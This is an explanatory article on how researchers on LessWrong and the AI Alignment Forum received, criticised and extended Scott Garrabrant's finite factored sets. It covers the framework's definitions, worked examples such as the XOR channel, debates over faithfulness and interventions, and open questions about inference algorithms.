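# How researchers received and extended Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets

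## What finite factored sets are, and the case made by those who explained them

Finite factored sets are a mathematical framework for reasoning about time and causation. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence, presented them in May 2021 as an alternative to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs. In a causal graph, the nodes are variables, and arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. Garrabrant uses factors instead of arrows. He writes the set of possible outcomes as a product of independent factors, somewhat as 6 can be written as 2 × 3, and works out which variables come before others from the factors each one depends on.

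The discussion that followed was small and took place mostly on two connected web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* index page lists 27 posts, ten of which Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote.

Garrabrant started from admiration for Pearl, whose method can often infer which variables come before which without experiments, using only a table of how often each combination of values occurs. For some graphs, the table is enough to determine the whole graph, barring exact numerical coincidences. But in *Finite Factored Sets*, the talk that introduced the framework, Garrabrant (2021) called this "kind of cheating", because the method begins with variables that somebody had to choose. The formal paper, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong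 variables.

One way to avoid relying on a fixed list of variables is to admit every variable definable on the outcomes, but many of these are functions of one another. For example, given two bits and their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree, any two of the three values determine the third. Pearl's early method has no good way to infer causal order from observations of variables related in this way. Garrabrant therefore treats the fixed list of variables and the difficulty with deterministic relationships as one problem.

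Daniel Filan (2021), in *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, drew out another of Garrabrant's motives, which was to model agents that predict the results of their own choices. Filan's example is a player of the board game Go. The player's forecast depends on what will happen, the move depends on the forecast, and what happens depends on the move. Drawn as arrows, these dependencies form a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain. Garrabrant answered that the loop comes from conflating a variable with a coarser copy of itself. The forecast is a rough description of the outcome, and in his framework a rough description of something never comes later than a detailed one. His answer reflects a view he called "variable non-realism", which holds that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. On this view, if X and X′ are copies of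 each other, it makes no sense to ask which of them Y depends on. Garrabrant was unsure whether this view or determinism was his real disagreement with Pearl.

### The definitions

A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that do not overlap and together cover it. It acts as a variable, or as a question whose answers are the parts. Rohin Shah (2021), a DeepMind researcher, summarized the theory in issue 163 of his *Alignment Newsletter* and explained this idea with a menu of six foods and four questions about them.

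| Food | Type | Temperature | Starting letter | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chai | drink | hot | C | 1 |
| sprite | drink | cold | S | 1 |
| lava cake | dessert | hot | L | 2 |
| strawberry sorbet | dessert | cold | S | 2 |
| lasagna | savory | hot | L | 1 |
| caesar salad | savory | cold | C | 2 |

A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions of that set, each with at least two parts (if the set has more than one element), such that choosing one part from each partition always picks out exactly one element. Garrabrant calls these partitions factors. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

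Type and temperature factor the menu because each combination fits exactly one food. The only cold dessert, for example, is the sorbet. Starting letter and number of words factor it too. Starting letter and temperature do not, because "L and hot" fits both lava cake and lasagna while "L and cold" fits nothing. The numbers of answers must multiply to the size of the set, so type and starting letter, with three answers each, cannot factor a set of six foods. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations and a set of 16 has more than 181 billion, but a set with a prime number of elements has only one. Garrabrant was surprised to find the sequence of these counts missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and added it.

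The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that settles its value. More exactly, it is the smallest set H of factors such that any two elements which agree on every factor in H lie in the same part of X. Two further definitions rest on it:

- X and Y are orthogonal when their histories share no factor: h(X) ∩ h(Y) = ∅.
- X is before Y when h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and strictly before Y when h(Y) is also larger.

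Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics, the regions of spacetime from which an influence could have reached an event. If one event can affect another, the first event's past light cone lies inside the second's.

If the menu is factored into type and temperature, the question "Is it a drink?" has the history {type}, so it is orthogonal to temperature. The number of words depends on both factors, since a savory dish could be lasagna or caesar salad. Temperature is therefore strictly before number of words. If the same menu is instead factored into starting letter and number of words, number of words has only itself in its history and temperature depends on both factors, so number of words is strictly before temperature. "Before" always depends on the factorization, so anyone who wants to infer an order from data has to show that it holds in every factorization consistent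 with the data.

### Evidence and the fundamental theorem

History is harder to define once there is evidence, which is represented by the subset E of elements that remain possible. The history of X given E is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions. First, the factors in H must determine the value of X within E. Second, they must be free to vary independently of the other factors within E, meaning that for any s and t in E, the element that takes its values on H from s and all its other values from t is also in E. Without the second condition, there would be no single smallest set.

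Shah's example uses strings of three bits, with each bit as a factor. With no evidence, the history of the first bit is just the first bit. If we learn that all the bits are equal, only 000 and 111 remain. The first bit still determines its own value, but it is no longer enough for the history, because combining the first bit of 000 with the last two bits of 111 gives 011, which the evidence excludes. Adding the second bit does not help, because combining the first two bits of 000 with the last bit of 111 gives 001, which is also excluded. The history therefore grows to include all three factors. If the evidence were only that the first two bits are equal, the history would include just those two, because the third could still vary freely.

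X and Y are orthogonal given E when their histories given E share no factor. They are orthogonal given a variable Z when this holds for each value of Z.

The main result connects this bookkeeping to probability. Consider the distributions that make the factors independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its values on the factors. By the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, X is orthogonal to Y given Z if and only if X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every such distribution. In symbols, for all parts x of X, y of Y and z of Z,

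P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z).

The words "in every distribution" matter because two variables can be independent in one distribution without being orthogonal. If the factors are two bits, the first bit and the XOR of the two have overlapping histories, since the XOR depends on both bits, so they are not orthogonal. Yet if the second bit is a fair coin, the XOR is 1 half the time whatever the first bit is, and the two are independent. If the second bit is instead 1 nine times in ten, they are dependent, because the XOR is 1 with probability 90% when the first bit is 0 and 10% when it is 1. So orthogonality guarantees independence, but inferring orthogonality from independence in a single body of data requires assuming that the independence is not this kind of coincidence.

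Conditional orthogonality is the counterpart of d-separation in Pearl's theory, the rule for reading off a causal graph which variables must be independent, given others. Garrabrant finds the definition of conditional orthogonality simpler, though he offered his audience no intuition for the hybrid condition and asked them to judge it by its consequences. One consequence is that if X is orthogonal to Y and also to W, then it is orthogonal to the pair (Y, W), because the history of the pair is the union of the two histories. Ordinary independence lacks this property. For example, the XOR of two fair bits is independent of each bit but determined by both together.

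The proof of the theorem is about eight pages long and assigns polynomials to subsets, then factors them. Shah could follow each step but wrote that "globally it's just a sequence of non-trivial steps to me".

### Two arguments in its favor

Shah argued for the theory by pointing to deep learning. A neural network learns which features of its data matter, and this may be most of what intelligent thought consists of. Existing models of causal inference take the features as given. Finite factored sets let one compare different ways of dividing outcomes into features and still ask causal questions about any of them. Shah warned that he had taken more liberty than usual in interpreting the results, and he noted that nobody had yet applied the theory to learned features. His argument fits the mathematics, in which every partition counts as a variable. But it would be an overstatement to say that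 the theory finds the useful features, because its definitions do not rank partitions by how useful they are to think about.

Shah also addressed the natural worry that factors are independent by definition, while most things in the world, such as rain and a wet sidewalk, are not. A causal graph would represent these as two nodes with an arrow between them. Shah instead uses three factors, which can be independent of one another: whether it rained, whether the sidewalk would get wet if it rained, and whether it would get wet if it did not rain. "Is the sidewalk wet?" is then an ordinary partition whose history contains all three factors. The history of "Did it rain?" contains only the first, so rain comes strictly before the wet sidewalk.

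The drawback is that the factored set has eight elements but the observer can distinguish only four outcomes, because on a rainy day nobody learns whether the sidewalk would have been wet if it hadn't rained. Garrabrant allows for this by defining a model as a factored set together with a function from its elements to the observed outcomes, so several elements can map to the same outcome.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a favorable view by another route in the comments under Garrabrant's talk. He began with Pearl's approach and changed as little as he could. A causal graph with N nodes amounts to a model with 2N variables, since each node has its own noise variable and is a deterministic function of that noise and its parents in the graph. Christiano kept the independent noise variables but dropped the graph, so that each observed variable can be any function of the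 noise. Every such function has a unique smallest set of noise variables on which it might depend. That set is its history, and Christiano thought it "the most natural way to recover something like causal structure". In his view, the framework generalizes the usual causal concepts so that they still make sense when some variables determine others.

Christiano disliked the presentation. The name had confused him by drawing attention to factored sets as opposed to variables, a difference he considered "basically a red herring", and he would have presented everything in terms of variables. Garrabrant conceded some of this, saying that his surprise at the missing integer sequence had influenced both the name and the talk. But he would not go back to graphs. He thought they helped people coming from Pearl and were no use after that, partly because he was interested in applications other than inference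 from statistics. Christiano agreed that his own preferred picture, a graph linking noise variables to observed ones, was natural only for someone starting from Pearl.

Christiano's version is probably the quicker introduction for a reader who knows some statistics, and the 2024 restatement of the theory as factored space models also makes every variable a function on a product. But Christiano's version puts less emphasis than the menu does on the fact that the same outcomes can be factored in different ways, with different orders in time.

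### Worked examples and pictures

Filan had raised a different complaint about presentation during the talk. In Rob Bensinger and Garrabrant's annotated transcript, *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he says he liked it when causality came from pictures he could look at, and asks whether the new theory has any. He supplied one in his interview, using points on a plane. Each point has an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. Each coordinate slices the plane into parallel lines, and choosing one line from each family fixes a single point. This is only an analogy, because the plane is infinite. Filan then posted two worked examples of conditional orthogonality on July 6 and 7, 2021, just before Garrabrant's post on that subject.

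Thomas Kehrenberg wrote his toy examples in March 2022 because there was so little secondary literature. He rebuilt three small graphs, familiar to students of Pearl, as factored sets. The most instructive is the collider, in which A and B both cause C, and are independent until C is known. Kehrenberg's factors are A, B and the roll of a die. C is the XOR of A and B unless the die shows a six, in which case C is 0. With no evidence, A and B have separate histories, and both come strictly before C.

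Now suppose C = 1. One possible element has A = 1, B = 0 and a roll of 1, and another has A = 0, B = 1 and a roll of 2. A hybrid that takes A from the first and everything else from the second has A = 1 and B = 1, which makes C = 0 and contradicts the evidence. The history of A must therefore include B, so the two variables are no longer orthogonal, as Pearl's theory predicts. Kehrenberg also includes the die in that history. This is unnecessary when C = 1, because every roll except six is compatible with every remaining choice of A and B, but the die does belong there when C = 0. In both cases, A and B are not orthogonal.

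The other two graphs, a chain and a common cause, also gave the expected results. Kehrenberg said these were consistency checks that used none of the theory's more exciting properties. Kehrenberg called the rule for conditional histories "not exactly easy" but felt it was closer to a fundamental law than d-separation, and still thought a graph was a very good way to see which variables depend on which.

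Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had a similar experience. Reviewing Garrabrant's talk for the site's retrospective on 2021, he wrote that he had thought about the framework a good amount but kept returning to Pearl's diagrams, partly because of his aversion to combinatorics. Garrabrant replied with a link to an "underrated post" on translating between factored sets and graphs. He may well have meant Kehrenberg's post, which fits that description.

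The most widely read explanation was Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, from December 2022. Wache wrote it after a workshop on distillation, the rewriting of difficult research for a wider audience, which the researcher John Wentworth led at SERI MATS, a training program in AI alignment. The post has 174 points on LessWrong, compared with 148 for the original talk. Its sets are collections of colored shapes, and its partitions are properties such as color, form and whether a shape is filled in. Wache shows collections that fail to factor, for example because there is no orange star, and includes short exercises with the answers hidden further down the page. To find a history, the reader looks at rings drawn around the shapes and works out which properties determine which ring a shape is in. A LessWrong staff member, kave, praised the exercises and came to picture factorizations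 as boxes in many dimensions, but found the pictures less helpful toward the end, where the post covers causal inference.

Wache left out the definition of conditional orthogonality to keep things simple. She also shortened the theorem to "two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent", omitting "in every distribution". This does no harm until the closing example, where she infers the direction of causation between two bits from a single table of frequencies. Her readers began to object at that point.

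## Can the direction of influence be read off the data?

Wache's closing example has two bits, X and Y, and a third bit Z, which is their XOR.

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1% (Z = 0) | 9% (Z = 1) |
| X = 1 | 81% (Z = 1) | 9% (Z = 0) |

X and Y are dependent, since X is 0 in 10% of all cases but in 50% of the cases where Y is 1. From these two variables alone, Pearl's method cannot determine whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both, because each of those graphs can produce any joint distribution over two bits.

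Z supplies an extra clue. When X is 0, Z is 0 in one case out of ten, and when X is 1, Z is 0 in nine cases out of ninety. Both rates are 10%, so X and Z are independent. Wache counts a factored set as a model of the table only if independent variables are orthogonal in it and dependent variables are not. It follows that X is strictly before Y in every model, including models with factors that nobody observes:

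1. X and Z are independent, so h(X) ∩ h(Z) = ∅.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so h(X) ⊆ h(Y) ∪ h(Z). None of h(X) lies in h(Z), so h(X) ⊆ h(Y).
3. X and Y together determine Z, and the same reasoning gives h(Z) ⊆ h(Y).
4. Z takes both values, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so h(Y) is larger than h(X).

The simplest model has X and Z as its factors and computes Y from them. A noisy communication channel would work this way. The sender transmits X, the channel flips the bit whenever Z is 1, and the receiver gets Y. X and Z are independent because the channel flips nine bits in ten whatever the sender transmits.

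### A program that draws Y first

Ben Lang, a physicist who read the post, wrote a short program that seemed to refute the conclusion, because Y appears to influence X in the code. The program draws Y first, making it 1 with probability 18%. It then draws X, which is 1 with probability 1/2 if Y is 1 and with probability 81/82 if Y is 0. A million runs produced 00 10,102 times, 01 90,204 times, 10 809,880 times and 11 89,814 times, which matches Wache's table apart from a little noise.

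Wache agreed that Y causes X in this program, but replied that the program makes X and Z independent only because Lang chose exactly the right numbers. X and Z are independent when P(00) · P(10) = P(01) · P(11), and in the table both products are 0.0081. A program that draws Y first has three probabilities to set, and almost every setting breaks the equation. For example, if the 1/2 becomes 0.6, Z is 0 with probability 12.2% when X is 0 and 11.8% when X is 1. If X and Z are instead drawn separately and Y is computed from them, X and Z stay independent whatever their probabilities. Lang accepted this, and called the program's independence a "fine tuned coincidence" of the kind the method assumes does not occur.

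Wache's reply is correct, but the gap between 12.2% and 11.8% is so small that a standard statistical test would need more than half a million observations to have a good chance of detecting it. The gap is unusually small because the example uses a value near 1/2. With 0.9, the two figures are 35.7% and 16.7%, a difference that a modest sample would reveal. So a process that runs from Y to X can mislead somebody with limited data even if it isn't exactly tuned. *When Dependence Disappears*, an article about the faithfulness assumption, argues that dependence this weak causes the same difficulties for causal discovery as full independence, and that nonlinear systems can produce it naturally because effects that vary with the state of the system average out.

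### Why rule out coincidences?

Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure, not from a coincidence of exact probabilities. Another reader accepted that Wache's inference followed from faithfulness but saw no reason to assume faithfulness here. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a standard book on causal discovery, contains a theorem that faithfulness holds with probability 1 for linear models whose coefficients come from smooth distributions, but Wache constructed her Z as a deterministic function of X and Y for a particular purpose.

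The reader offered a case in which construction does break faithfulness. Suppose X causes both Y and Z, and each is an exact copy of X. Z then determines both X and Y, so X and Y are independent given Z, even though an arrow connects them. Wache answered that three copies of a variable are really one variable, so the graph shrinks to a single node. In her own example, no two variables are copies. But she conceded that the conditions of the book's theorem were not met, and she could not completely rule out that her graph might shrink in some other way. The reader later looked at a paper she had mentioned but was not reassured, and still wanted a precise and reasonable assumption that would exclude Y causing X.

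The fundamental theorem partly provides one. If X and Z are not orthogonal in a factored set, then by the theorem at least one distribution that keeps the factors independent makes X and Z dependent. The difference between P(x ∩ z) and P(x) · P(z) is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. So if the factors' probabilities are drawn from a smooth distribution, X and Z have probability zero of being independent by accident. This holds even though Z is a deterministic function, since every variable in a factored set is a deterministic function of the factors. The argument covers finite sets. *The Fundamental Theorem for Measurable Factor Spaces*, a later post on infinite ones, expects a similar result for causal graphs with more general variables, but says that nobody has established it in general,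 as far as its author knows.

That still leaves the choice between factored sets. A different reader pointed out that conditional independence already has measure zero. The possible probability tables for two bits form a three-dimensional space, and the tables in which X is independent of Z form a surface inside it, which has no volume.

An ordinary arrow from X to Y needs tuning too, which makes this difficulty more serious than it may seem. The probability that Y differs from X has to be the same when X is 0 as when X is 1 (here it is 90% in both cases), and the arrow alone does not explain why. Shah's treatment of rain and the wet sidewalk, applied here, would use three factors: X, the value Y would take if X were 0, and the value Y would take if X were 1. X is strictly before Y in that factored set, but the history of Z contains all three factors, so X and Z are not orthogonal and the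 set is not a model of Wache's table.

The independence therefore favors one special structure, in which a single source of noise flips Y in the same way whatever X is. It does not in general favor influence from X to Y over influence from Y to X. Someone who already finds that structure plausible, as an engineer would for a communication channel, should take the independence as strong evidence for it. Without a reason to expect such noise, the independence is a coincidence whichever way the influence runs.

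The reader who raised the problem of measure zero had some sympathy for defining causal relationships as the ones that did not give probability zero in advance to an independence that the data increasingly support. The reader admitted that this definition was made up and was not Pearl's. Somebody else replied that Pearl's rules already do much the same thing. When two variables are independent, Pearl's method concludes that they have no common ancestor, although a graph with a common ancestor could produce the independence by a measure-zero accident. That seems right, so anyone who rejects Wache's inference only because it assumes faithfulness would also have to reject much of ordinary causal discovery. But the framework relies more heavily on faithfulness, because it applies the assumption to every variable that can be defined on the outcomes.

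Eigil Rischel, another commenter, saw a likeness to existing methods that use the errors of a regression. These methods predict Y from X and check whether the errors are independent of X, then repeat the test with X and Y exchanged. If the errors are independent of the predictor in only one direction, the methods treat that direction as causal. Wache's example fits this pattern closely if Z is the error. Z is independent of X when we predict Y from X, but it depends on Y when we predict X from Y, since Z is 0 with probability 1/82 if Y is 0 and 1/2 if Y is 1. The regression methods explicitly assume noise of a certain form. Wache's version makes a comparable assumption, but it is easier to miss because it is implicit in the choice of XOR.

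### Hidden common causes

Wache also had to allow for an unobserved variable W that influences both X and Y. She found four causal graphs that fit the independences among X, Y and Z. In each, X either influences Y directly or shares a hidden cause with it, and the same is true of Z. Y does not cause X in any of the four.

Wache first tried to eliminate hidden causes by arguing that X and Y fully describe every outcome, so they must determine W. Readers objected that a hidden variable can carry information that the observed variables lack. One imagined smoke coming from a kitchen window and screams from the same house. A fire could cause both, but each can occur with or without a fire, so observing them does not settle whether the house is burning. Another reader pointed out that X and Z are interchangeable in Wache's example, so she could not consistently accept a hidden cause behind Z while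 ruling one out behind X, as she had done.

Wache agreed that the argument was wrong and replaced it, partly with a reader's help. The new argument starts from a graph in which W is a common cause of X and Y. Y and Z determine X, so Y, Z and W together also determine X. But in this graph, once W is known, Y and Z provide no further information about X, so W must determine X by itself.

This rules out a common cause that affects X only probabilistically, such as a fire that makes smoke more likely but not certain. But it does not rule out a hidden variable W if X is an exact readout of W. Wache treats that case as equivalent to X influencing Y, which is reasonable only if one regards copies as the same variable, as Garrabrant does. Someone who distinguishes a pressure gauge from the pressure would accept the argument and still deny that the gauge influences anything. The staff member kave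 loved the post but was unsure about its emphasis on causal rather than temporal inference.

### Medians and fair coins

The LessWrong user cousin_it had found a different problem in 2021, in the comments under Garrabrant's talk. Whenever X and Y each have probability 1/2, X is independent of X XOR Y, even if X and Y are strongly related. For example, X could be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. The independence then results only from dividing both at the median, so it makes no sense to conclude from it that height comes before age.

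Suppose 30% of people are above both medians, 30% are below both, and 20% fall into each of the mixed groups. Then Z is 0 for 60% of the people in each height group and each age group, so Z is independent of both X and Y. The four-step proof therefore puts height strictly before age and also age strictly before height. That is impossible, so no factored set models this table. Someone who checks every independence would not get a wrong answer from the theory, but someone who tested only whether X was independent of Z would.

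The theory fails on two fair coins and their XOR for a similar reason. Any two of the three variables are independent, so their histories cannot share a factor. But any two also determine the third, so each history must lie inside the union of the other two. Together these conditions would make all three histories empty, but only a constant variable has an empty history, and none of these variables is constant. So the theory has no model for the uniform distribution on four outcomes, perhaps the simplest one to ask about.

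Garrabrant answered that such probabilities are not in general position, his term for being free of coincidences relative to a given structure. This is correct by definition, but it is a weak defense because probabilities of exactly 1/2 usually have an explanation. For example, a median splits people into halves by design, and a coin is fair because its two sides are nearly alike.

cousin_it pressed the point by adding constraints to three yes-or-no variables one at a time. With no independences among them, there is little to infer. Making two of them independent still does not help much. If their XOR is then fixed, so that any two determine the third, the method can conclude that the third variable is downstream of the other two. But if some of the probabilities are then set to 1/2, the method stops working. cousin_it wanted to know which real cases have just the right amount of coincidence.

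In reply, Garrabrant repeated his complaint that Pearl's method depends on a choice of variables. In the standard example of smoking, tar and cancer, someone could have started instead with the total amount of harmful material in the body and the proportion of tar to cancer. This is a good reason to look for another method, but it doesn't answer cousin_it's question.

Garrabrant also raised the possibility of extending the theory to account for symmetries. Another commenter thought something fundamental might need reworking and suggested an analogy from linear algebra. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix leaves unchanged, and its eigenvalue is how much the matrix stretches along that direction. When two eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, any two different directions in their plane work equally well, so the plane is a more natural object than any particular pair.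 Similarly, with two fair coins, any two of the three variables X, Y and Z can serve as factors. A theory built on this analogy might return all three factorizations together, whereas the present theory finds no model.

### Searching through many variables

In practice, a researcher would have to find a variable like Z among many candidates. The LessWrong user passinglunatic warned that testing more functions of the data turns up more spurious independences. Three observed bits give three pairs to test, but their eight possible outcomes allow 127 different yes-or-no questions, which form 8,001 pairs. In a finite sample, some pairs will look independent only because their dependence is too weak to detect. Any such mistake about an X and its Z would lead, through the proof, to a false conclusion about time. Pearl's methods have the same problem, but they involve testing far fewer variables.

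One of Wache's readers asked how to identify the right factorization, and whether this was easier than guessing Z directly. Wache replied that infinitely many factored sets model the table, and that in practice one suspects an order and then proves it from the histories. She thought a formal procedure probably existed but did not know whether anyone had written it up. From playing around with both, it seemed to her that the search was easier with factored sets than with graphs.

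Lang's program and a noisy channel produce identical tables, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them, but data from changed conditions could. If a sender transmits 1 with probability 50% instead of 90%, the channel still flips bits at the same rate, and X and Z remain independent. But if Lang's program sets Y to 1 with probability 50% and its other settings stay the same, X and Z are no longer independent. Z is then 0 with probability 2.4% when X is 0 and 33.6% when X is 1.

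## What "before" means, and what can be done with it

Even when the histories are certain, "before" may not mean what it appears to mean. cousin_it, who raised the problem of medians, illustrated this with some envelopes that have numbers inside. One of three things happens:

1. Alice reads three envelopes. Bob reads ten, including Alice's three.
2. Alice reads three envelopes and tells Bob the results. Bob then reads seven more.
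3. Bob reads ten envelopes, then tells Alice the contents of three.

If the factors are the numbers in the envelopes, the history of Alice's knowledge has three factors, and Bob's has the same three plus seven more. Alice's knowledge is therefore strictly before Bob's in every case, even the third, where she learned everything from him. cousin_it thought this looked more like "depends on fewer basic facts" than like causation.

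Forgetting makes the order even stranger, because it can move someone's knowledge earlier even though it happens later in time. Suppose Alice and Bob both read the same ten envelopes, so their knowledge has the same history. If Alice then forgets one number, the history of what she still knows shrinks to nine factors, and her knowledge is now strictly before Bob's.

Christiano agreed that it was not totally right to call this a causal relationship, but he defended the definition. He argued that if Alice's perception is perfect in every possible world, then what she knows never differs from what the three envelopes contain. Her knowledge and their contents are therefore the same variable, and how she learned the contents no longer matters. Garrabrant endorsed this view, at least provisionally, and thought it pointed to his largest disagreement with Pearl.

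Christiano's defense depends on people reading and repeating numbers perfectly. If people sometimes misread a number or repeat it wrongly, and each possible mistake has its own factor, we can compare what Alice and Bob believe about the three envelopes they have in common.

| What happens | Knowledge, if nobody can make a mistake | Beliefs about the three shared envelopes, if mistakes are possible |
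|---|---|---|
| Each reads separately | Alice's strictly before Bob's | Neither before the other |
| Alice tells Bob | Alice's strictly before Bob's | Alice's strictly before Bob's |
| Bob tells Alice | Alice's strictly before Bob's | Bob's strictly before Alice's |

In the last row, Bob's beliefs depend on the three numbers and on his own misreadings. Alice's depend on all of that and also on any error made when Bob tells her, so her history is larger. When the model allows for these errors, Bob's beliefs therefore come before Alice's, which matches the direction in which the information passed.

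This answers cousin_it for most real messages, which are never perfectly reliable. But Garrabrant wanted a theory that could also handle perfect copies. He told Filan that two calculators are not strictly deterministic functions of each other, but effectively are in a high-level model, and that such models are useful. Those models have no errors that could be used to tell which copy came from which.

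### Time without causation

Garrabrant's own defense was that he was describing time, not causation. He chose the word partly because only a constant can come strictly before a factor. He told Filan that factors feel like the primitive things that came first, with everything else built out of them. The relation also works like ancestry, in that if X is before Y and Y is before W, then X is before W. But nothing in the theory corresponds to Pearl's parents, the direct causes of a variable.

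He had also long wanted to derive time from something simpler. His previous framework, Cartesian frames, treats the world as a function of an agent's choice and the state of its environment. He was dissatisfied with it because it assumed that one could change the choice and the environment separately. Working out what that assumption meant led him to orthogonality.

None of this explains what a scientist would learn from knowing the order, and Garrabrant admitted that he had no great answer. Causal knowledge is usually considered useful because it helps us predict what will happen if we step in and change something, but his view of variables has a drawback here.

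### What happens to interventions

In a structural equation model, each variable has an equation that computes it from other variables and from noise. passinglunatic pointed out that two such models can carry the same information and still respond differently to interventions.

Wache's noisy channel can illustrate this. In one model, the sender's bit X enters the channel, and the received bit Y is X XOR the noise bit Z. In another, a hidden source sends the same bit to the channel and to a display, and X is only what the display shows. X, Y and Z take the same values in both models on every run, and both models give the same factored set, with the source bit and Z as factors. But forcing X to be 1 can change Y only in the first model.

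Garrabrant accepted that structural equation models have extra structure he was ignoring. He held a non-realist view of variables, on which the display and the source bit were one variable. This view is consistent, but an engineer deciding whether to repair the display or the transmitter needs to distinguish the display from the source bit.

Pearl expresses the distinction with his "do" operator. P(X | Y = y) is the probability of X after we observe that Y is y, and P(X | do(Y = y)) is its probability after we force Y to be y. A high reading on a pressure gauge is evidence of high pressure, but not if we pushed the needle up by hand. In March 2022, Chris van Merwijk asked on LessWrong what the equivalent of "do" was for finite factored sets. He was told that there isn't one, because "do" requires talking about causally impossible worlds and a factored set contains only possible ones.

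That answer is right about forcing an arbitrary variable, but factored sets support some interventions. Garrabrant had told Filan that one could view a factored set as a theory of intervention, because each element is a list of factor values and we can change one value while leaving the others alone. Intervening is harder when a variable depends on several factors.

Garrabrant took this up in November 2022 with the idea of a "counterfactable" event. An event is counterfactable if it screens off its own history from everything we care about, meaning that once we know the event happened, how it came about makes no further difference to those things.

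Garrabrant turns a causal graph into a factored set by giving each node one factor, whose values are the possible rules for computing the node from its parents. In the example of the rain and the wet sidewalk, rain has no parents, so its factor determines only whether it rains. The sidewalk's factor has four values: always wet, always dry, wet only if it rains, and wet only if it does not. "It rained" is counterfactable because we can change the rain factor without changing the sidewalk's. "The sidewalk is wet" is not counterfactable because it doesn't specify whether rain was responsible. We could make the sidewalk wet by setting its factor to "always wet", or by making it rain when the rule is "wet only if it rains".

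Pearl's "do" corresponds to setting the factor to "always wet", which leaves the rain unchanged. So Garrabrant could reproduce "do", but only by remembering the graph he had built the factored set from. He also showed that ordinary conditioning amounts to choosing among the more specific events at random, in proportion to their probabilities. He considered both rules bad in general and thought the right choice depended on how the agent reaches its decision.

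One reader doubted that real events could be counterfactable. To ask what would have happened if a snowstorm had hit Vermont last night, we have to ignore the previous day's weather, which did not lead to a snowstorm. The full history of almost any event on Earth includes nearly everything that happened here before it, so a counterfactable event might have to describe the whole state of the world. Garrabrant replied that we can take a shared past as given, which makes the histories much smaller, and that we can use a coarser description of the world. He also suggested treating counterfactability as a matter of degree. These are sensible ways to build a model, but the modeler still has to decide which details to ignore.

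### From small examples to an algorithm

Rohin Shah began his 2021 summary with two applications, learned features and embedded agency. (An embedded agent is one whose thinking is part of the world it acts on.) He returned to them at the end and wrote that, beyond a few small examples of inference, "we actually haven't done that yet".

One obstacle is the number of variables. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible outcomes, and each of the 4,140 ways to partition those outcomes is a variable. Four questions give more than ten billion variables. Garrabrant doubted that the theory would lead to tractable learning. He told Filan that inferring time from statistics made the most sense for a trial that could be repeated "an obnoxious number of times". He hoped somebody would write a program to search for proofs and produce new examples of temporal inference, even if the program had no practical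 use.

Suppose we have a list of which variables are orthogonal and which are not, and we want to know whether X is before Y in every factored set that fits the list. Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm could always answer this, even with unlimited time.

Each of the two obvious methods can confirm only one of the two possible answers. A program could search for a factored set that fits the list but does not put X before Y, which would show that the order does not follow. If it found none, the question would remain open, because a counterexample might have more hidden factors than any factored set the program had tried. Alternatively, the program could search for a proof that the order does follow, like the one for Wache's table, but failing to find one would also leave the question open. If mathematicians could prove a limit on how large a factored set the program needs to check,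 the first method would always finish, though it might still take far too long.

Garrabrant also suggested inferring time without using independence. A model with five yes-or-no factors has five free probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over eight outcomes has seven. The distributions the model can produce therefore form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all distributions, and data that fell on that surface would be evidence for the model. This might help when no two variables are independent, but he offered it as a direction for research and gave no procedure.

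In January 2023, David Reber asked about using finite factored sets for causal representation learning, which tries to learn from raw data which variables to use and how they affect one another. He wanted to know whether an algorithm based on the theory could learn objects and their physics from a video, or identify the concepts inside a large language model. Matthias G. Mayer, who was working on extensions of the theory, replied that he was writing up the decidability of temporal inference in the finite case and would probably turn to efficient inference next. He expected to publish results in about a month under the name "Logical Time Theory".

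The decidability result does not seem to have been published. None of the posts listed on Mayer's LessWrong page is about it. His long paper, *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), is about which independences follow from the independence of the underlying factors, and extends that part of the theory beyond finite sets. So anyone who wanted to try Reber's idea on a video would probably have to invent the algorithm first.

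### Concepts and interpretability

A newsletter that covered Wache's post described finite factored sets as apparently more capable than Pearl's approach, and suggested that they might help people build AI systems whose causal workings are easier to interpret. Wache asked for a correction, because she valued the theory as a different language for causality, and therefore for embedded agents and decision theory, and did not think it was about interpretability. The newsletter adopted her wording, and its writer explained that the mention of interpretability was meant to give readers some context.

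The newsletter's guess had some basis, because Garrabrant had discussed a similar idea with Filan. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green, and is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Someone who thinks in terms of number and grueness can describe every symbol, but the two will usually be correlated. Combining them with XOR recovers color, which is independent of number. By the same reasoning as in Wache's table, number and color both come strictly before grueness, which is a statistical reason to treat color as the more basic concept. Garrabrant wondered whether individual neurons in a neural network might likewise be scrambled versions of more basic features.

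Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts a particular system uses. Garrabrant did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly to networks. He saw the example as a proof of concept and said it was a side effect of his work on agents.

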